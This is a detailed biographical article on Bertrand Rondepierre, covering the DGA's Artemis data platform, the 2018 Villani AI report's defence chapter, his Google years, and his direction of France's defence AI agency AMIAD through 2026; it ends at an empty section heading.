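# Bertrand Rondepierre: armament engineer, Google research manager and first director of France's defence AI agency

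## Education and first work at the French defence procurement directorate

Bertrand Rondepierre is a French armament engineer and the first director of AMIAD, the agency that the armed forces ministry created on 1 May 2024 to build and deploy artificial intelligence (AI) for the military. He began at the ministry's procurement directorate, the DGA, and worked on the 2018 Villani report on AI. After helping to plan French defence AI, he left to manage research at Google, one of the leading companies in the field, then returned to the state to carry out the plans. Much of the public information about him, especially about his early years, comes from the ministry that employs him or from his own testimony.

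### The DGA and its engineers

The DGA (Direction générale de l'armement) develops and buys the equipment of the French armed forces. It dates from 1961, when the state put its military programmes under a single management, according to the preface that Édouard Philippe wrote as prime minister for *Corps de l'armement* (2018), an anniversary issue of the armament engineers' magazine, Le magazine des ingénieurs de l'armement. In June 2025 Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the DGA, told deputies that it was paying out 50 to 70 million euros every working day, according to the transcript in Theatrum Belli's *Audition d'Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général de l'armement* (2025).

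The corps of armament engineers supplies the DGA's senior technical staff. In the French administration, a corps is a professional body in which an official holds a rank while moving between posts, sometimes outside the state. Parliament established this corps, which has military status, by a law of December 1967. Philippe said it was created because France wanted its own engineers who could build an independent nuclear strike force. He said the corps now keeps technical command of the country's main instruments of sovereignty inside the state and serves as a reserve of expertise for other ministries, international bodies and private firms.

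The corps expects some of its armament engineers to leave the DGA. The magazine's list of appointments for the winter of 2017–2018 includes engineers going to the missile maker MBDA, the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation and the World Bank. It lists none going to a foreign technology company, so Rondepierre's later move to Google was less ordinary than these.

Most of the corps comes from École polytechnique, or "X", an engineering school near Paris that also has military status. A columnist in the same issue, writing under the pen name Philippulus, put the share at 70 per cent, fixed in the corps's statute, and warned colleagues against dropping the figure. Students compete for places on their results at the end of the Polytechnique course, then complete their training at a more specialised school. One such school is ENSTA in Saclay, where members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house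 of parliament, met young armament engineers. In August 2026 the government appointed Bruno Bellier, an armament engineer who had spent most of his career at the DGA and the ministry, as director general of Polytechnique (École polytechnique, 2026).

### His degrees and his start at the DGA

Rondepierre entered Polytechnique in 2010, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. The ministry's profile of him also lists Télécom Paris, a school of telecommunications and computing, and the MVA, a master's degree in mathematics, computer vision and machine learning. AASSDN, an association of former members of the French defence intelligence services, reprinted the profile in *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026).

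He took the master's at the school that ActuIA calls by its old name, ENS Cachan, and the ministry by its new one, ENS Paris-Saclay. After the name change, the school moved from the suburb of Cachan to the Saclay plateau.

Neither source dates his graduation. Students usually spend three years at Polytechnique and at least one more at the second school, so one who entered in 2010 would have started work in 2014 or 2015. He places his best-known DGA project in 2015, which by this estimate was soon after he started work.

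If his memory is right, Rondepierre became interested in AI before there was much demand for it. On 29 January 2025 he told the National Assembly's defence committee that, when he was "prospecting" in industry after his AI training, companies told him that AI was not a key subject (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He named no company, and the French verb he used could mean that he was looking for a job or that he was sounding out firms for the state. He told the story to show the effect of the Villani report, which he credited with waking up public and private decision-makers in 2018, so it also reflects well on a document to which he had contributed. His dating is consistent with the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview on the ministry's website in which he said that defence AI began to gain ground in France in 2015–2016.

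Little information is available about his posts at the DGA. The ministry's profile says he began his career there, but gives no job title, unit, rank or date before moving on to the Villani mission. He gave the deputies none of these details either. The March 2018 issue of the engineers' magazine lists job moves within the corps from September to December 2017, when Cédric Villani's team started work, but does not include Rondepierre. His age would not have excluded him, since the lists include two engineers born in 1992. He may have kept his DGA post while he worked for Villani, or the magazine may have missed him, but four months of listings are not enough to tell.

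### Artemis: a cloud for military data

Artemis, a programme for storing and processing large volumes of military data, is the piece of DGA work that Rondepierre publicly claims as his own. Its name is a French acronym for an architecture for the mass processing and exploitation of information from many sources. Explaining the need for it, he told deputies that in 2015 critical questions were emerging about how to store data, process it in bulk, and find the processors to do so.

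Four years later, two DGA officials gave a much fuller explanation in *Artemis, un socle nécessaire au développement de l'IA au ministère des Armées* (Emmanuel and Robin, 2019). One was the project's manager and the other a technical adviser to the head of the directorate. They started with the growth of the data. The forces had kept adding sensors and information systems, and the sensors had become more precise. A civilian company with this problem rents a cloud platform from a supplier such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or the French firm OVH. The supplier runs the machines and the standard software, and the company's developers write only the application they need.

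The ministry could not do that for its most sensitive work, because it would have had to hand its data to a supplier. Most of the big suppliers were foreign, and the two officials considered even dependence on a French private firm hardly tolerable for sovereign missions. The ministry had therefore built closed, largely monolithic systems, which were slow to change and shut out new software from civilian developers. Artemis was to give the ministry its own cloud, with interfaces so close to the commercial ones that an outside firm could move its software across almost immediately.

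Emmanuel and Robin gave two reasons, secrecy and geography, for not simply copying a commercial cloud onto military machines. Civilian firms tend to put all their data in a "data lake" with few internal barriers, so that anyone can reuse it. The ministry has to separate several levels of classified information, as well as personal data and intelligence data that fall under their own laws, and it must be able to trace who did what. A commercial platform can also rely on large data centres and fast connections, whereas Artemis had to work on ships that lose contact altogether and at overseas sites with poor links.

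For a developer inside the ministry, the system would work roughly like this:

- A data scientist looks up the available data in a catalogue, subject to access controls, and opens a "sandbox", a separate working area.
- There the data scientist can train a neural network on real operational data without altering the data or disturbing the applications already running.
- The finished application goes into Artemis at one of its frequent updates, and users run it when they need it.

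Outside firms would rarely have access to the classified system, so under the plan they would get a development kit and an internet test platform loaded with unprotected data. Military laboratories would have a closed local version. In Emmanuel and Robin's example, a service that wants better training simulators loads representative data on its local system, invites several firms to write algorithms that imitate enemy behaviour, and tests the entries itself without tying up the main platform.

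### From proof of concept to first order

The DGA launched the programme in November 2017, according to Atos (2019), the French computing group that became one of its main contractors. It chose a 15-year framework agreement called an innovation partnership, which lets a public buyer pay to develop something that does not yet exist and then buy the result without a new tender. Three companies or consortia entered the first phase. The defence electronics group Thales was working with the IT services firm Sopra Steria on a trial architecture and on algorithms for cybersecurity, intelligence, image processing and maritime surveillance (Thales, 2018).

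Thales and Sopra Steria had their proof of concept by the end of 2018 and won a place in the second phase, according to Satellite Evolution's *French defence procurement agency selects Thales and Sopra Steria* (2019). So did a consortium of Atos, the consultancy Capgemini and the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. Atos agreed to design the platform and develop three applications for intelligence and information processing. Capgemini took on three more, for cybersecurity, military health and predicting equipment failures. The consortium's academic partners included ENS Paris-Saclay, where Rondepierre had earned his master's.

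The competition ended in 2021, when the leading competitors, Thales and Atos, announced a joint company called Athea. The DGA gave the two groups a shared contract to prepare Artemis for full-scale use, according to DefenseMirror's *Thales, Atos Form JV for Big-data, AI in Defense* (2021). About 100 experts worked on that stage for more than a year, ActuIA reported. On 24 June 2022 the DGA placed the first order for an operational platform, by then called Artemis IA. According to the DGA's announcement, *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022), delivery would begin in 2023, the joint intelligence staff would be the first users, and support would last three years. Uses in cybersecurity, health, maintenance and maritime surveillance were to follow.

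Artemis had produced demonstrators by that point. The DGA said it had deployed them inside the ministry and that operational users had tested them. It also said the results had confirmed the platform's benefits, though it was judging its own purchase. It is unclear whether the intelligence staff received a working platform in 2023.

### "I plead guilty"

At the January 2025 hearing, Édouard Bénard, a deputy from the left-wing GDR group, said that Artemis IA, which he dated to 2022, had still shown no concrete results. He asked whether the delay pointed to a structural difficulty with AI projects in France. Artemis IA was launched in 2017, so the wait was about five years longer than he suggested.

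Rondepierre replied, "Je plaide coupable" ("I plead guilty"). He said he had conceived the project in 2015, when the environment and the technologies were probably not mature enough, and that "we" had probably been right a little too early. He did not dispute Bénard's description or point to an Artemis platform in service. He acknowledged that people could question the money spent and the speed of execution, then gave the ministry's new chatbot as an example of something that did exist, without connecting it to Artemis.

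Rondepierre is the only source for the claim that he conceived the programme. Emmanuel and Robin do not mention him, and neither do the companies in their announcements. This is weak evidence against his claim, since press releases seldom credit individual officials. Two years from idea to tender is also unremarkable for a defence ministry. What he means by "conceived" is less clear. If his estimated graduation date is right, he had been working for about a year at most. A newcomer can draw up a first design, but other people would have had to adopt it, fund it and put it out to tender, and someone else was managing the project by 2019.

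His explanation of the delay is only partly convincing. The technology was indeed immature in 2015. Artemis relies on open-source software that packages applications in "containers" and spreads them across many machines, and Kubernetes, now the most widely used tool of this kind, reached its first stable version only in July of that year. But by 2022 the DGA considered the technical choices proven, so immaturity in 2015 cannot explain what went wrong afterwards. Rondepierre was not there when those later problems arose, since he joined AMIAD from Google only in February 2024.

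The procurement itself seems a more likely explanation for the earlier years, since it took more than four and a half years to get from the launch to an order for an operational system. Emmanuel and Robin had also warned in 2019 that the main obstacle to sharing data in an administration is often organisational. They proposed putting each data store under a supervisor responsible for the legal rules on the data, how long the ministry kept it and who could share it.

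Rondepierre's own testimony supports them. Elsewhere in the same hearing, he told deputies that intelligence, tactical and logistics data were still kept separately under different classifications, and that the ministry's handling of secrets was still modelled on paper documents locked in safes. Much of the problem Artemis was meant to solve thus remained ten years after he says he conceived it. He said his main task for 2025 was to find technical ways to bring such data together, which would still leave questions of practice, risk and perhaps regulation.

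## The Villani mission and the years at Google

In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a member of the National Assembly and a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal in 2010, to propose an AI strategy for France and Europe. The inquiry, known as the Villani mission, ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Through it, Rondepierre moved from designing military data systems to advising on national policy.

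### The mission and its members

Villani's report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), lists six mission members besides Villani. Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin worked for the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy. Marc Schoenauer, a research director at the computing institute Inria, had worked on AI since the late 1980s. The sixth, Rondepierre, was listed as an armament engineer at the DGA and was the only member from the armed forces ministry.

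He was not the mission's rapporteur, the usual title in French inquiries for the person who writes the report. Nobody on the list has that role, and the word appears only beside Cornut's name, as her job title at the digital council.

A short biography at the back of the report fills in part of his early career. It gives 2015 as the year he took up his post at the DGA and describes him as an architect of digital and AI projects for defence. It also shows that he still belonged to the DGA while he worked for Villani. The date and the description fit his later claim to have conceived Artemis in 2015, although the biography does not mention the programme. He may well have supplied the text himself, but if so, he did it years before anyone asked him to account for the delays.

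Villani wrote in the foreword that the team worked full time. Over six months it interviewed hundreds of experts, ran an online consultation that drew thousands of contributions, and travelled as far as Palo Alto and Beijing. Three of the experts came from Google, Rondepierre's next employer, but there is no sign that the interviews led to his job.

### The chapter on defence and security

The report ends with five sector chapters, the last of which covers defence and security in seven pages. Rondepierre told deputies in 2025 that he had contributed to it. As the team's only member from the ministry, he was the obvious person to draft it, but the chapter is unsigned and he has not claimed to have written it alone. The team had interviewed officials from the DGA and the army staff, and people from Thales, Atos and Sopra Steria, which were then competing for Artemis.

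The team started from the fact that civilian companies now led the field. The armed forces and the police had valuable data, such as satellite images, radar signals and maintenance records, but not enough people or money to use it on their own. Entrepreneurs and researchers had the skills but knew little about the state's needs. Secrecy made it hard for the two groups to work together, since the data often could not leave the state's control.

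According to Villani's team, the available staff could process about 20 per cent of incoming data at best, and would eventually manage less than 2 per cent. The team gave no source for either figure. With the same number of analysts, that fall would mean a tenfold increase in data. The team proposed software to help people search and sort the material, for example by finding a scene in hours of video that analysts would otherwise have to watch in full. It stressed that this was different from automating decisions.

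Other proposed uses included detecting unfamiliar cyberattacks, clearing mines with robots and sparing investigators from watching videos of torture. Some were mundane, such as filtering calls to the emergency services so operators could reach the urgent ones sooner.

The team worried most about dependence on foreign suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service was using software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and the team wanted French or European firms to be able to do such work in future. It also pointed to ITAR, the American rules on the arms trade. The team believed these rules could apply, even retroactively, to any defence product with an American link somewhere in its production chain, so a single component could give the American government a say over a French export.

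### What the team recommended

The main proposal was a shared technical platform with a "sandbox" where companies could test their algorithms on operational data, close to the intended users. The forces could then put a successful product into service without rebuilding it. A single office would handle companies' applications and have to answer within a set time. The state would also prepare datasets for outside researchers and allow trials in the field or at test centres such as the DGA's.

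This was very close to Artemis, which the DGA had just launched and which a footnote cites as already moving in that direction. Rondepierre was presumably on the team because he had this kind of experience, so the overlap is not improper, but it means the chapter cannot serve as independent support for the Artemis approach.

A second group of proposals concerned the data itself. The team wanted the ministries to treat collecting and labelling data as an operational priority with its own funding, and to rethink the rules on secrecy. It suggested several ways to declassify material automatically:

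- Classification could expire on a fixed date.
- The state could declassify large batches at once.
- A standard transformation could make data less sensitive. An image may be secret only because it reveals how good the sensor is, for instance, and the state could share a version that hides this.

The team also asked for specialists who understood both AI and military or police work, and for budgets reserved for AI. It looked to the Défense Lab, a ministry project that brought together the DGA, the digital directorate and the armed forces staff, for coordination. It did not propose a separate defence agency like the one Rondepierre now runs.

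The chapter covers civil liberties in less detail. The team acknowledged the danger of mass surveillance and said officials should study the risks before collecting and combining data. It wanted experiments to stay within the law and under the existing oversight commissions. However, it designed no new safeguards, a noticeable omission given its detailed plans for getting data to developers.

### Autonomous weapons

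The report discusses lethal autonomous weapons in a separate chapter on ethics. Rondepierre has claimed involvement only in the defence material, and it is unclear whether he meant to include these pages. They are relevant because the team's position was close to the state's, and because Rondepierre, as head of AMIAD, would later face the same questions.

France had opened the international discussion of lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Villani's team argued that the difficulty was defining what a treaty would cover. Governments would resist a broad definition because it would include weapons that armies already had, while a narrow one might cover nothing that anyone was likely to build. The team preferred a scale of autonomy modelled on the one for cars, which runs from level 0 (a person does all the driving) to level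 5 (the car handles any situation as well as a person). On such a scale, remotely piloted systems, missile defences and torpedoes would not count as lethal autonomous weapons.

The team believed this would calm the debate. It thought the public mainly feared something like level 5, which would need a technological breakthrough that many experts considered distant and not very credible.

The comparison with cars weakens this reassurance. In the same report's transport chapter, the team proposed authorising level 4 functions, which need no driver in certain conditions, from 2028. A weapon at an equivalent level could find and attack targets without an operator in a limited setting, such as a stretch of sea or a section of a front line. The question of who decides to kill would therefore arise long before any machine matched human judgement in every situation.

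The team did not propose that France give up such weapons in advance. It restated the French position that a human is always responsible for using lethal force, and noted that international law already requires a state to review the lawfulness of new weapons. It argued that France could lead on regulation without giving up advanced capabilities and falling behind other states. Among the measures it suggested studying were:

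- a required level of interaction between the operator and the machine
- periodic reviews of systems that keep learning
- a way to abort a mission or destroy a weapon remotely

Its most distinctive idea was an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The team argued that export controls on military equipment would not contain the necessary software, because it came from civilian companies, and that anyone trained in AI could adapt it into an improvised weapon. It was right about civilian software, but it exaggerated in saying that turning a program's digital reaction into a physical one added no complexity, since a working weapon still needs reliable hardware.

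### What the state took up

The government quickly acted on the wider Villani report's call for a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, selecting four in 2019, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. Rondepierre told deputies that the report had led to investment in research institutes and to a first strategy that had "several successes", according to the Assemblée nationale transcript. As evidence of those successes, he said that the ministry already had about 400 use cases for AI when he arrived in 2024. A use case can be just an experiment, though, and he added that the ministry then needed to get more of the technology into the field.

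The defence chapter's influence is harder to trace. In his interview with the French Ministry of Armed Forces, Rondepierre dated the breakthrough in French defence AI to 2019, when the minister, Florence Parly, presented her priorities. It is unclear how many of those priorities came from the chapter. Artemis and the Défense Lab were already under way or planned when the team wrote it, so neither counts as a recommendation that the ministry later adopted.

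The proposals on secrecy seem to have fared worst, since Rondepierre was still describing much the same problem to deputies seven years later.

### Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind

After the mission, Rondepierre joined Google. According to the ministry's profile, which AASSDN reprinted, he held management posts at Google Research and then at Google Brain, ran research projects in generative AI, and took part in the merger with DeepMind. He told deputies that he had worked for Google DeepMind before his present post.

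The different names are compatible. Google Brain was a team within Google Research, the company's general research division, and specialised in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. It became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In April 2023 Google combined Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, so a manager at Brain would have joined the new laboratory without changing employer.

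He can hardly have joined Google before the Villani mission ended in March 2018, and he began work for the ministry on 1 February 2024, so he spent less than six years at the company. He spent at most nine or ten months of that time at the merged laboratory.

The profile does not include his start date, job title or place of work. It also does not mention any model, product or scientific paper, so his contribution to Google's generative AI remains unknown. "Management posts" could mean anything from leading a small team to running a department. Taking part in the merger could mean helping to plan it or simply managing a team that went through it. The ministry has an obvious interest in presenting its director as an experienced leader from a top laboratory, so its description is weak evidence that he held a senior rank, though this is no reason to doubt that he worked there.

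His reasons for going are also unknown, and he did not explain them to the deputies. The chapter he had worked on warned against relying on companies from outside Europe, and he then went to work for one of the largest. The move is compatible with that warning, since an engineer who wants the state to master AI can learn a great deal at a company that leads the field.

### Why engineers come back

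At the January 2025 hearing, Bernard Chaix, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, complained that young French engineers were rushing to the United States because they could not get decent funding at home. Rondepierre replied by mentioning his own time at Google DeepMind and said he had seen a number of engineers return to "missions de souveraineté", work that helps the country act independently.

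He attributed this partly to the political situation, without naming specific events, and partly to a wish for meaningful work. He said that experts wanted to give several years of their lives to their country, and that the number who applied to AMIAD after the minister's announcements had astonished him. He did not think money alone had driven people abroad, and said France had failed to show them clearly what opportunities it offered. In 2018, Villani's team had recommended both better pay for public researchers and efforts to attract expatriates.

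He gave the example of Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 that develops large language models and has since become a partner of his agency. It had brought together French and foreign staff from larger technology companies. This is good evidence that AI specialists will come to France for the right job, but much weaker evidence that they will work for the state, because Mistral, as a private company, can offer commercial salaries and a share in its success. Rondepierre's own move is a better example, but it is one case. He was also speaking as an employer with posts to fill, and he gave the deputies no figures for how many others had done the same.

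Rondepierre told deputies that he had set up the agency expecting many of its recruits to leave eventually for large AI companies, and that he wanted to keep these moves within the French and European industry.

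## Appointment to AMIAD and what he has done there

The armed forces ministry hired Rondepierre on 1 February 2024, three months before AMIAD existed. Two weeks earlier, the ministry had adopted its AI strategy, which already included the technical hub that now makes up most of the agency. Other people probably wrote most of the strategy, and Rondepierre has described his job as carrying it out.

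The armed forces minister, Lecornu (2024), publicly announced the appointment on 8 March at a parade at École polytechnique. In his speech, *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées*, he told the students that one of their alumni would run the new agency. He compared it to France's atomic energy commission, which Charles de Gaulle created in 1945 and which began work on the nuclear deterrent. He also promised 300 engineers and doctoral researchers, and a classified AI supercomputer that would be Europe's most powerful and would enter service in 2025.

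The government created AMIAD by decree 2024-376 of 23 April, which took effect on 1 May. It is a "service à compétence nationale", an office with nationwide duties that is part of its ministry and has no separate legal personality. The rules on its internal organisation, which Rondepierre signed as director, followed on 4 September in the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024). It is unclear whether the ministry published a separate order appointing him, so the length and terms of his appointment are unknown.

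### The director's powers

Rondepierre reports to the minister through an executive committee, which the minister chairs and which sets the ministry's AI strategy. Its permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA, the ministry's secretary general for administration and its director general for digital affairs. The committee gives him regular access to the most senior people in the ministry, who also have a say in what he does.

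The September instruction gives him authority over the agency's staff and lets him create or abolish small units for support work and one-off tasks. He can sign defence contracts, and he chairs the commissions that examine them. He is also the ministry's "technical authority" for defence AI, which means he issues formal opinions on other departments' AI work. His deputy runs the agency day to day.

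AMIAD develops AI products, buys them from companies, tests outside suppliers' products and can certify the results. A company may therefore have to submit its software to an agency whose own engineers could have built a competing version. The instruction makes a quality unit responsible for testing methods, but that unit is part of the branch that manages the agency's own projects. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD was not competing with the private sector.

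The agency also depends heavily on the DGA. AMIAD's headquarters are at Bruz, near Rennes, on the site of the DGA's centre for information technology and electronic warfare. That centre does some of AMIAD's recruiting, and the DGA makes some purchases for the agency. AMIAD's research hub is at Palaiseau, on the Polytechnique campus, and it has a small office at the ministry's Paris headquarters in Balard.

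At the January 2025 hearing, Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from the left-wing LFI group, asked who gave AMIAD its orders. Rondepierre replied that he worked under the minister and was free to decide what was useful in AI, but in practice consulted the armed forces, the DGA and the administration before drawing up plans. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he called this a balancing act that was working well for the moment. The committee's chairman, Jean-Michel Jacques, had warned him that colleagues would defend their territory and cite the risk of prosecution as an excuse for doing nothing. Rondepierre acknowledged that he sometimes met such reluctance.

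### Fields of use and ways of working

AMIAD summarised its mission as "Mettre l'IA en production" ("Put AI into production") in *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), its slides for a conference in La Rochelle that July. In practice, this meant turning the ministry's existing experiments into reliable tools.

Rondepierre divides the work into three fields:

- **Administrative AI** serves the ministry as a large employer, in areas such as finance, health and human resources.
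- **Operational AI** helps staff who have some time to think. They might use it to analyse images and intelligence, or to plan logistics.
- **Embedded AI** runs inside missiles, aircraft, sensors and robots, and has to respond in real time.

For each project, the agency can build the product itself, commission it from a company or develop it with one. Joint work suits cases where the ministry's data is too sensitive to leave its control. Rondepierre told deputies that if a company offered the right quality at the right price and in time, he had no reason to use his own teams. But he wants the state to keep the skills to do the work alone.

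### The budget

The ministry announced about 2 billion euros for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. Rondepierre, who put the total at 1.8 billion, told deputies that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the money to AMIAD. Many programmes remained with the DGA, under their usual managers.

He gave this answer to Frank Giletti, a deputy from the far-right RN group, who had asked how much of the money for the planned autonomous combat drone would go to AI. The 2025 budget bill authorised 700 million euros of commitments for the drone. Rondepierre did not give a figure for AI because he was not responsible for the programme.

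The only published budget figure for AMIAD itself is hard to interpret. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives it as 300 million euros. If that is the total up to 2030, the agency controls roughly 15 per cent of the 2 billion euros announced for defence AI. If it is an annual figure, it is slightly more than the ministry's average yearly spending on all defence AI, about 286 million euros (2 billion over seven years). An annual budget of that size would contradict Rondepierre's testimony, so either the figure covers several years or ActuIA was counting money that other departments spend.

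Sébastien Saint-Pasteur, a Socialist deputy, asked whether the ministry had enough people and money to keep up with the United States and China. Rondepierre said his own resources were sufficient for his mission, and that the first task was to use them well. His answer is weak evidence that they were sufficient, because a serving official could hardly have told a public hearing that his minister had underfunded him.

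### Staff

AMIAD started with about 50 experts from existing ministry teams, who joined it from September 2024. By 1 January 2025 it had 105 people, and Rondepierre expected 115 within a few months. The target was 300 by the end of 2026.

To reach its staffing target, the agency had to add 195 people in 24 months, or about eight a month, and replace anyone who left. It had hired 50 to 60 experts in its first eight months, or six to seven a month, so the target was ambitious but not unrealistic.

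He wanted about three-quarters of the recruits to be technical staff and a tenth of the agency, or roughly 30 people, to be military. The officers would come from operational posts rather than computing, stay for two or three years and then return to their units. He argued that some of the forces' future commanders would then know from experience what AI could do. Civilian pay could not match the private sector's, but he said new government pay scales meant salary was no longer an obstacle. He also mentioned that some of his experts had gone to sea on the Forbin, a French navy frigate, an attraction few private employers could offer.

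It is unclear whether AMIAD has met its staffing target. In the profile that AASSDN reprinted in March 2026, the ministry still gave the target as 300 staff by the end of that year. An undated AMIAD job advertisement, *Ingénieur en développement embarqué expert F/H*, gives a figure of more than 300 "d'ici 2027" ("by 2027"). This could equally mean a delay of up to a year or the start of 2027, which is the original deadline.

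### Products

Rondepierre told the deputies it was too early to claim that AMIAD, then nine months old, had met its objectives. The agency had, however, delivered a chatbot for the whole ministry in 2024. It had also worked with the army's technical section on defences against drones, and during an exercise on the Larzac plateau in southern France the army showed a gun that helps its operator aim. He said the chiefs of staff had seemed "rather satisfied", but gave no figures for how often the gun hit its target or how many people used the chatbot.

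His most definite claim was about information warfare. He said the military's cyber defence command had been using AMIAD's tools since 2024 to detect foreign influence campaigns that spread fake images, videos and recordings, and that the agency was also building systems to design a response and achieve an "operational effect". That could cover counter-campaigns as well as the labelling of fakes, but he declined to give details in public.

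Air combat was at an earlier stage. AMIAD was working with the air force on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many simulated fights. The plan was to test the algorithms in the air force's training simulators before considering them for an aircraft. Rondepierre had already asked French companies whether their demonstrators could fly soon. He had run into established practices, some of which he considered legitimate, and would not give a date.

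In March 2025 Lecornu also tasked the agency with developing autonomous robots that operate as a pack. By October 2026 the armed forces had a robotic unit project called Pendragon, which probably grew out of this work. In *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, written for the news site Numerama, the journalist Thierry (2026) discussed Pendragon and a command and control system called Arcadia with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director.

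France failed to obtain European funding for Arcadia, which involves Mistral AI, Thales and the engine maker Safran, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The objection was that the project was too French, at least for now. It is unclear how much of Arcadia is AMIAD's own work, so the failure is weak evidence about Rondepierre's management.

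### Asgard

The supercomputer is the clearest case of a promise kept on time. In October 2024 the ministry announced it would buy the machine from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. It opened the supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris, in September 2025, within the year Lecornu had set. It is less clear when the machine came into full use.

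Engineers can use Asgard to train AI models on data too secret for a commercial cloud. The state does not control the supply of its most important parts, although its name is a French acronym that begins with "architecture souveraine" ("sovereign architecture"). Rondepierre told deputies that the American company Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the processors used for AI, and that the ministry had to buy them through its partners. He said that finding a French or European alternative was outside his remit and a matter for the finance ministry and the president's office.

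He was also frank about the limits of the ministry's computing power, saying that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would take up the whole of "the current computer". He said this eight months before Asgard opened, so he may have meant an older machine or the one on order. He also warned that the new computer would be obsolete within a few years, so the state will have to keep paying to stay in the same position.

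### Partners in industry and research

These limits make the agreement with Mistral AI more important, since it gives the ministry access to a company that already trains large models. Rondepierre signed a memorandum of understanding with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, on 4 March 2025. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the two sides would do joint research on robotics, automation, models that handle several kinds of data, and models small enough to run on military equipment. They would also adapt some products for wide use by the forces.

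Five weeks earlier, Rondepierre had told deputies that the ministry would benefit from Mistral's expertise, while Mistral could tell other customers that the armed forces trusted it and would gain experience with unusual material such as satellite images. He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. Thierry reported that by October 2026 the forces were using Mistral's technology for tasks including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling the Pendragon robots.

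AMIAD also signed an agreement in 2025 with Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale fighter. The agreement matters for his air combat plans because an AI program can fly an aircraft only if the manufacturer gives it access to the aircraft's systems.

The Mistral signing took place at the opening of the Palaiseau research hub, whose researchers focus on longer-term questions and publish their work when security allows. On 18 February 2026, AMIAD and the engineering school ENSTA agreed to set up LARIAD, a joint laboratory for robots and drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées*. The laboratory is too new to judge by its results.

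A separate international centre for defence AI is due to open in Rennes in the summer of 2027. Its staff of at least 34, half of them French, will work on shared methods for testing military AI and making allied systems compatible. AMIAD will continue to build systems for the French forces, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026). Six allied countries had expressed interest by mid-November 2026, but none had formally committed.

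### Buying AI faster

On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, by then the armed forces minister, opened a new AMIAD building at Bruz. There she declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which lets a government depart from the usual European rules on public purchasing. The ministry argued that ordinary procedures were too slow and made it hard to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin said the change would cut some delays from months to weeks, according to the press release reprinted in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

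Rondepierre's agency, AMIAD, is responsible for carrying out the decision, which gives it more influence over how the whole ministry buys AI. The ministry defined defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. A strict reading would exclude a chatbot or a payroll tool, although Vautrin also spoke of benefits for intelligence and cybersecurity. The decision's effect will largely depend on how broadly the agency interprets the definition.

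In January 2025 Rondepierre described a problem that faster purchasing does not solve. To put an algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft, the state needs both the AI company and the large contractor that controls the vehicle's systems to cooperate. He said that the ministry would have to write its requirements differently, and promised the first concrete cases within months. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DGA was still revising its contract clauses so that military systems could take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. The revision suggests that the DGA agrees with him about the problem, but also that existing contracts had not solved it.

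### The digital commissariat and his current position

The ministry has also been reorganising its digital services, which could reduce AMIAD's independence. Since 1 September 2025 the Commissariat au numérique de défense (CND) has brought together the ministry's digital policy directorate, its network operator and the DGA's digital agency. General Erwan Rolland became its first commissioner.

Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy from the centre-right Horizons group, raised the issue while the CND was still a plan. She had reported on part of the defence budget and recommended clearer management of the ministry's digital policy. She told Rondepierre that, at first sight, the CND seemed to complicate matters, and asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep, since it answered directly to the minister.

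Rondepierre supported the reform and said he was spending much of his time on it. He had to handle hosting and other infrastructure himself, and wanted the CND to take over that work so he could concentrate on AI. He said that AMIAD would join once it had finished growing, and that the ministry could start to consider a "possible convergence" from the end of 2026. He expected to keep reporting to the minister.

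Seven months later, the Ministère des Armées' *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) set out a firmer plan for AMIAD to join the CND in 2026. It did not mention any special reporting line for AMIAD's director. The CND also reports directly to the minister, so Rondepierre might have to report through General Rolland after the merger.

It is unclear whether the merger has happened. AMIAD's recruitment notice for a *Chargé GRH F/H*, a post starting on 1 September 2026, still described the agency as attached to the minister. This suggests the merger had not yet happened when the notice was written, though human resources departments often reuse old descriptions.

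It is also uncertain whether Rondepierre himself was still director in December 2026, though he probably was. The latest clear evidence is a ministry profile naming him as director, which AASSDN reprinted on 1 March 2026. The June press release on the Bruz building does not mention him, and Droniou spoke for the agency to Numerama in October. Neither fact is a sign that he has left, since ministers usually dominate such announcements and deputies often give interviews.

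## His public positions on sovereignty, autonomous weapons and regulation

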